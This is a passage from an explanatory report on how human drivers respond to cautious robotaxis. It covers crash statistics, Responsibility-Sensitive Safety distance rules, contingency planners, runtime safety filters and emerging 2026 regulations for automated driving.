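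Crash rates per mile can separate the two explanations. *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. It counted only crashes serious enough that people would normally report them to the police. Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. If human drivers strike and get struck equally often, Waymo's ratio of striking to being struck is 0.09/0.60, or 0.15, close to Jang's figure. So the ratio seems to be lopsided because Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle ahead.

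The numbers here are fairly small. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes of all types involving driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles. According to ScienceBlog, a separate study by Waymo of 56.7 million miles through January 2025 found a slight increase in rear-end strikes on its cars in Phoenix. The safest conclusion is that Waymo shows no sign of a large general increase. This doesn't rule out an increase for other companies, whose cars may brake differently.

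Waymo's own comparison covers about 220 million driverless miles, through March 2026. Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about three instead of 50), and 82% fewer crashes with airbag deployment. These figures include crashes that other drivers caused, so they are strong evidence about overall safety. They don't measure how well the software predicts reactions, because a car that keeps its distance and brakes early can avoid a crash even when its forecast is wrong. They also omit cases where a driver had to brake sharply for a Waymo car but didn't hit anything.

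Jang's data also contain possible evidence of hesitation. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the self-driving car was stationary at impact in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. Some may have been picking up passengers, and others may have stopped in the middle of a manoeuvre, like the Avride car in Dallas. Stopping may have made those crashes less severe, or it may have surprised the other driver.

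### Drivers who learn what the car will do

Drivers' responses also depend on what they expect a self-driving car to do, and some people may test or exploit a cautious one. In data from 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists one event in which the Waymo car struck a vehicle ahead, and that collision was simulated. The other driver had cut in and immediately braked, which the report calls "consistent with antagonistic motive". One event can't show how common such behaviour is. Crash records are also a poor source because they omit cases in which a driver forces a robotaxi to give way without a crash.

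Ordinary self-interest would be enough to change how people drive. In the merge game described earlier, the driver behind received a penalty of 0.4 for yielding, or 5 for holding her speed if the ego car merged anyway. If she thinks the ego car will give up with probability q when she doesn't yield, her expected penalty for holding her speed is 5(1 − q), which is less than 0.4 when q is above 0.92.

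If a driver thinks a human in a merging car would back off half the time, holding her speed has an expected loss of 2.5, so she yields. If she has learned that robotaxis back off 95% of the time, the expected loss is 0.25, so she holds her speed. The gap, the speeds and the merging car's movements can be identical in both cases, so a prediction network trained on human traffic would give the same forecast and overestimate how readily she yields to a robotaxi.

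More recordings of human-only traffic can't correct this, because no driver in them is responding to a car she recognizes as a robotaxi. In the adjustment formula, the driver's belief about the merging car belongs in C, and the recordings contain no examples where she believes it is a robotaxi. A simulator or world model trained on the same recordings has the same gap.

Drivers who find robotaxis unpredictable may also adapt by leaving more space behind them, which might explain part of the 40% reduction in rear-end strikes. Smoother braking is another possible explanation, and the crash rates are consistent with either.

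Robotaxis' own recordings include people's reactions to them, but these can go out of date. If a company updates its software so that its cars back off less often, drivers who still expect them to back off will hold their speed, and conflicts will increase until people learn the new behaviour. Drivers in a city where the service has just started will also have different expectations from those who meet robotaxis every day. Even a randomized trial of merging styles measures only how people respond at the time, so a company would have to repeat it as its software and other drivers' expectations change.

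## Limiting the harm when the model of other drivers is wrong

Some forecasts of other drivers will be wrong however good the model is, especially while people are still learning what robotaxis do. Even if 95% of drivers yield, the car has to cope with the other 5%. Developers therefore add safeguards that should prevent a crash when a driver doesn't react as predicted. These safeguards still rely on assumptions about other people, but much weaker ones than a forecast of who will yield.

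### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived the rules from the legal duty to take reasonable care. The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash. They can't keep it out of every crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop others from driving into it.

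One rule sets the following distance. It allows for a bad case in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind speeds up for its whole response time and then brakes only gently. The minimum gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its highest acceleration during that time, b is its gentle braking and B is the front car's hardest braking. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes b as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, so the car behind shouldn't need an emergency stop.

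Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The gap must therefore be at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car will never hit the one in front if it starts this response whenever the gap becomes too short and the car in front doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. The ego doesn't need to predict whether or why the driver ahead will brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to the RSS rules, a stricter check of the mathematics. But a proof can't show how often real drivers stay within the assumed limits.

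Wider limits cover more drivers but require longer gaps. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the gap would grow to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that traffic couldn't flow normally under that assumption, and they want regulators to set the values.

### What RSS assumes about the driver behind

When the ego follows another car, its own software controls the response time and the braking. When it merges in front of another car, both depend on the driver behind. The 40.4 m gap is safe only if that driver starts braking within half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² or more.

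A response time of half a second suits a computer better than a person, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the value to differ between the two. With a response time of 1.5 s, the required gap is 73.4 m. An ego car that pulls in 45 m ahead of the other driver and then has to make an emergency stop is safe if she responds within 0.5 s, but could be hit if she takes 1.5 s.

RSS therefore still relies on an interventional prediction that if the ego brakes, the driver behind will brake too. This is safer than assuming she will make room for a merge, because almost everyone tries not to hit a car directly in front of them. It is also a fixed rule rather than an estimate from recorded merges, which can overstate how often drivers make room because people tend to merge in front of courteous ones. However, the prediction fails if she is looking at her phone.

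Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately accept this dependence on other drivers. They considered letting a car change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, but rejected that rule because the car would block traffic. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car without priority may join a road if the driver who has priority can stop in time.

The rules also let a front car brake at any rate up to B and make the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance. RSS would therefore permit much of the needless braking that led to the Cruise and Zoox recalls. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say they don't require a front car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind because that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for someone ahead.

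If another driver breaks the rules, the ego must take evasive action if it can do so without causing another crash. It plans this using what the paper calls a "naive prediction", in which the other car keeps its current acceleration, or keeps braking until it stops. This prediction is marginal, meaning that it doesn't account for how the other driver responds to the ego, so the plan can fail if the ego swerves left and the other driver swerves the same way to avoid it.

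### Waiting to see the reaction

Another approach is to delay the decision until the other driver has reacted. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews planners that prepare for several outcomes at once. Such a plan splits into branches, one for each thing the other driver might do. The branches must share their first part, because the car can't yet tell which branch it will need.

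*CoPlanner* (2025) writes the cost of a plan in two parts:

J = J_shared(path up to t_b) + J_branch(path after t_b)

where t_b is the time at which the plan splits. In the merge, the ego might indicate and move toward the lane line for the first second. If the driver behind then makes room, the ego pulls in. If she doesn't, it drops back. The planner accepts a first part only if both continuations are possible from where it ends.

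The earlier example with courteous drivers shows why this helps. A smooth merge was worth 1, waiting 0 and a conflict −5. Suppose moving over and then dropping back is worth −0.2, because it wastes time and may annoy people.

| Chance that she yields | Commit now | Wait | Move over, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.889 (estimated from logged merges) | +0.33 | 0 | +0.87 |
| 0.675 (correct for this car) | −0.95 | 0 | +0.61 |

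With the third option, the planner makes the same choice with either number. Moving over first is better than waiting if the chance of yielding is above 1/6, compared with 5/6 for committing at once. The planner can therefore tolerate a much larger error in its forecast.

But the car now has to recognize whether the other driver is yielding. If it mistakes one refusal in ten for yielding, about 3% of attempts will end in a conflict. Zheng and colleagues suggest that software could decide once the estimated probability of one outcome passes a threshold, such as 0.95, but note that the decision is only as reliable as the estimate.

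Why she slowed matters less here than it did for the forecast, because a driver who slows for a queue ahead leaves the same gap as one who slows to be polite. The reason matters again if the queue clears and she speeds up while the ego car is halfway across the line, so the ego car should keep checking after it has committed.

A contingency plan also covers only the outcomes its designers included. A planner with branches only for "yields" and "holds her speed" may have no good response to a driver who accelerates to close the gap. The first part of the plan can also influence her, since the car's drift toward the line may make her slow down or speed up. CoPlanner allows for this by forecasting everyone's paths together, instead of treating the other drivers' movements as fixed.

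*Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) tests plans that split more than once. In a simulated motorway scene, a car had to overtake among four others, each of which might do one of two things, making 16 combinations. A planner that split its plan only once didn't finish overtaking in the time allowed, while one with four splitting times overtook safely.

This result comes from one simulated scene, and splitting more often didn't help in every interaction the researchers tried. Planning was also slow, taking a median of 2.14 seconds even with a cap on computation. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers about 43 m in that time, and the other driver may have reacted and changed her mind before the plan is ready.

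### Blocking actions that leave no way out

A runtime filter checks each action that the planner proposes just before the car carries it out. As Zheng and colleagues explain, many filters keep the car within a set S of situations with this property:

for every x in S, there is an action u such that f(x, u) is also in S

where f(x, u) is the situation that follows from x if the car does u. Every situation in S is safe, and from each one the car can always stay in S. The filter lets the planner do what it likes as long as the next situation is in S, and otherwise substitutes a different action. For example, if the ego is 41 m behind another car at 20 m/s and the planner wants to close in, a filter based on the RSS distance would make it stop closing at 40.4 m.

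To find S, engineers often use reachability analysis, which computes every position another car could reach. Suppose a car at 20 m/s can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After one second, it must be within a 5 m stretch of lane. After three seconds, the stretch is 44 m long. If the ego is outside the stretch computed for a given moment, it can't hit the other car at that moment, whatever the other driver intends.

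A filter can also block the car's progress, for much the same reason that the robots in crowds froze. Suppose the filter requires the RSS distance both ahead of the ego and behind it. With every car at 20 m/s and an ego 4.8 m long, it would need a gap of about 86 m to allow a merge, but drivers who keep two seconds apart leave only 40 m. At 5 m/s it would still need about 16 m, while the gaps in Isele's densest simulated traffic averaged 2.4 m.

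Engineers can shrink these distances by assuming more about other drivers. If they assume the driver behind will always brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap behind the ego car falls from 40.4 to 22 m. But the guarantee then depends on a stronger prediction of that driver's reaction, and estimating the braking rate from logged merges would bring back the bias that the filter is meant to protect against.

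A filter that brakes hard can also get the car hit from behind. Refusing to start a lane change is usually less risky than stopping suddenly, and the software in Avride's recall includes a check that can refuse lane changes.

Zheng and colleagues see filters and contingency plans as complementary. The plan preserves a way out while the other driver's intention is unclear, and the filter acts if that way out is about to close. They also find that researchers tend to have formal guarantees for physical hazards but rely on testing for situations unlike any the designers expected. One example is a pickup being towed backwards, where a filter that gets the direction of travel wrong will compute the wrong set of positions.

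### A model that reports when it lacks evidence

Filters and plans could work better if the world model indicated which of its predictions to trust. Ma and colleagues propose a "risk-informed world model" that would do this. They distinguish action-conditioned prediction, which estimates what may follow if the self-driving car takes a certain action, from causal identification, which establishes what the action would cause and requires explicit assumptions. Their model would make action-conditioned predictions and list the assumptions under which an engineer could treat them as causal.

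The model would also pay more attention to unlikely events that could change the car's decision. One suggested training objective is

L = L_dyn + λ_v L_value + λ_r L_risk + λ_m L_rec

The first term is the ordinary error in predicting how the scene develops. The other terms, weighted by the λs, are errors in estimating how good an outcome is, how close it comes to danger and how easily the car could recover. A pedestrian who may step out from behind a van adds little to the first term but much more to the risk term.

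While the car is driving, the model would pass its predictions, its uncertainty and any unsupported assumptions to a separate safety filter. At a left turn with a blocked view, the car could then turn, change its timing, creep forward to see more, wait, or give up the turn. Ma and colleagues want it to choose a more cautious option when the evidence is too weak to support turning.

This is a research direction, and Ma and colleagues report no experiments. The hardest part may be detecting inadequate evidence. If the training data contain only five merges in front of drivers like the one behind, a model could flag its estimate as unreliable. But in the courteous-driver example, the misleading estimate of 0.889 came from 450 merges and would look well supported. Ma and colleagues recognize that better-calibrated probabilities can't fix an error caused by a missing variable. The model would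 need some other warning, such as a record that human drivers chose when to make those merges.

Too many warnings would also be a problem. Ma and colleagues suggest measuring how often the model accepts an unsafe action and how often it delays unnecessarily.

### What current rules require

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a parallel technical regulation under an agreement that includes the United States. The UN regulation is not yet in force. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, according to a notice dated July 30 (United Nations, 2026).

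The regulation requires automated driving systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after release and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

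The regulation does address the car's effect on other people, in a provision against unreasonably disrupting traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarizes a change to the guidance on this provision that the UK proposed in April 2026. The new wording would clarify that normal interaction is allowed even if others have to adjust their speed, for instance when the car joins traffic from a slip road. But this doesn't require the manufacturer to show that others will respond as expected.

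NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists the main contents of the parallel technical regulation, including the driving task, the testing environment, the safety case and monitoring. The only item about interactions concerns the vehicle's own users. A manufacturer could include evidence about other drivers' reactions in its safety case, but the list has no separate requirement for it. A guidance document may add more detail. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes that document as covering evidence, and its drafters were due to submit a revised version in September.

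The European Union's approval rules for automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, call for documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users in relevant scenarios. These could include a driver refusing to yield.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which ministers must take into account when they authorize a vehicle. The government published a draft in June 2026 with the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft proposes the standard of a careful and competent human driver and covers five kinds of behaviour, including "interaction with other road users". Respondents to an earlier call for evidence associated this interaction with noticing others, anticipating their actions and communicating with them.

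These are mostly skills in reading other people. Communication is the closest to influencing them, because a signal works only if somebody understands it. One respondent raised the car's influence more directly, warning that human drivers might become more aggressive around overly cautious cars. The consultation reports this as an argument about how high to set the standard rather than as something for developers to measure.

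British agencies are also adapting the framework that driving examiners use. An examiner on a real road can see whether people brake or swerve because of the self-driving car, which a test among replayed traffic can't show. But one drive includes only a few merges and is unlikely to include a driver who refuses to make room.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is also built around a safety case. It covers interaction with people and other road users but sets no pass mark for how they respond. The developer chooses the evidence and has to defend it.

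US federal law doesn't require approval before a company puts a self-driving car on the road. Companies certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly through crash reports, investigations and recalls. This may change, because the administration is developing safety requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the Department of Transportation has also urged developers to stop their cars from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances.

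NHTSA plans to seek comments on how to assess automated driving and expects to identify driving skills that need objective and repeatable tests. Requiring repeatability could make the reactions in those tests less realistic. A dummy car on a fixed path behaves the same way every time because it ignores the car under test. Two human volunteers may respond differently to the same merge, but a test with volunteers could still be repeatable if it used enough of them and reported the share who yielded.

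These rules cover interaction with other road users, and several allow evidence about how those users react to the car's own actions, but none is known to require that evidence specifically.

### What a developer should show before release

A developer could start by listing the manoeuvres that depend on another road user's response and stating exactly what each one assumes, for example that the driver behind will brake at 4 m/s² or more within 1.5 seconds. Engineers can compare an assumption this specific with measurements from a test track or from cautious driving on public roads, whereas "other drivers will behave reasonably" is too vague to check.

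If no driver responds worse than assumed in n independent attempts, the true rate of such failures is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A developer who claims fewer than one failure in 1,000 attempts therefore needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. The drivers in these attempts should resemble those the car will meet after release.

The developer should then show what happens when the assumption fails. Engineers can test the safeguards in a simulator by giving the planner a forecast that everyone will yield, while the simulated drivers hold their speed or accelerate. They should report both the number of collisions and how many merges the car completes in normal traffic, since a car that never merges would pass the collision test.

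A new driving policy's good results in a simulator aren't enough if the simulator has been checked only with an older policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a new policy that very occasionally does something odd and confuses human drivers. A simulator that correctly predicted the old policy's crash rate may not model that confusion. Schofield and colleagues' tests with partly controlled traffic can expose some of these failures, but only for the paths that people drove in the recordings.

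Road mileage has a similar weakness. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal crash per million hours of driving, or about one per 30 million miles at 30 mph. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and strictly speaking, the count would have to restart whenever the planning software changed. Waymo's 220 million miles presumably cover many versions of its software, so they are limited evidence about the safety of an update that makes its cars merge more assertively.

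Close calls would show the effect of such an update sooner than crashes would. The car's sensors can measure how hard the driver behind brakes after each merge and how much room is left. Once the update has passed its safety tests, a company could release it to a randomly chosen part of its fleet and compare these measurements with those from the other cars. If drivers behind the updated cars braked hard more often, the company could withdraw the update before there were enough crashes to show a difference. Regulators could ask for these figures as part of the monitoring under the UN regulation and the annual performance review under the British Act.
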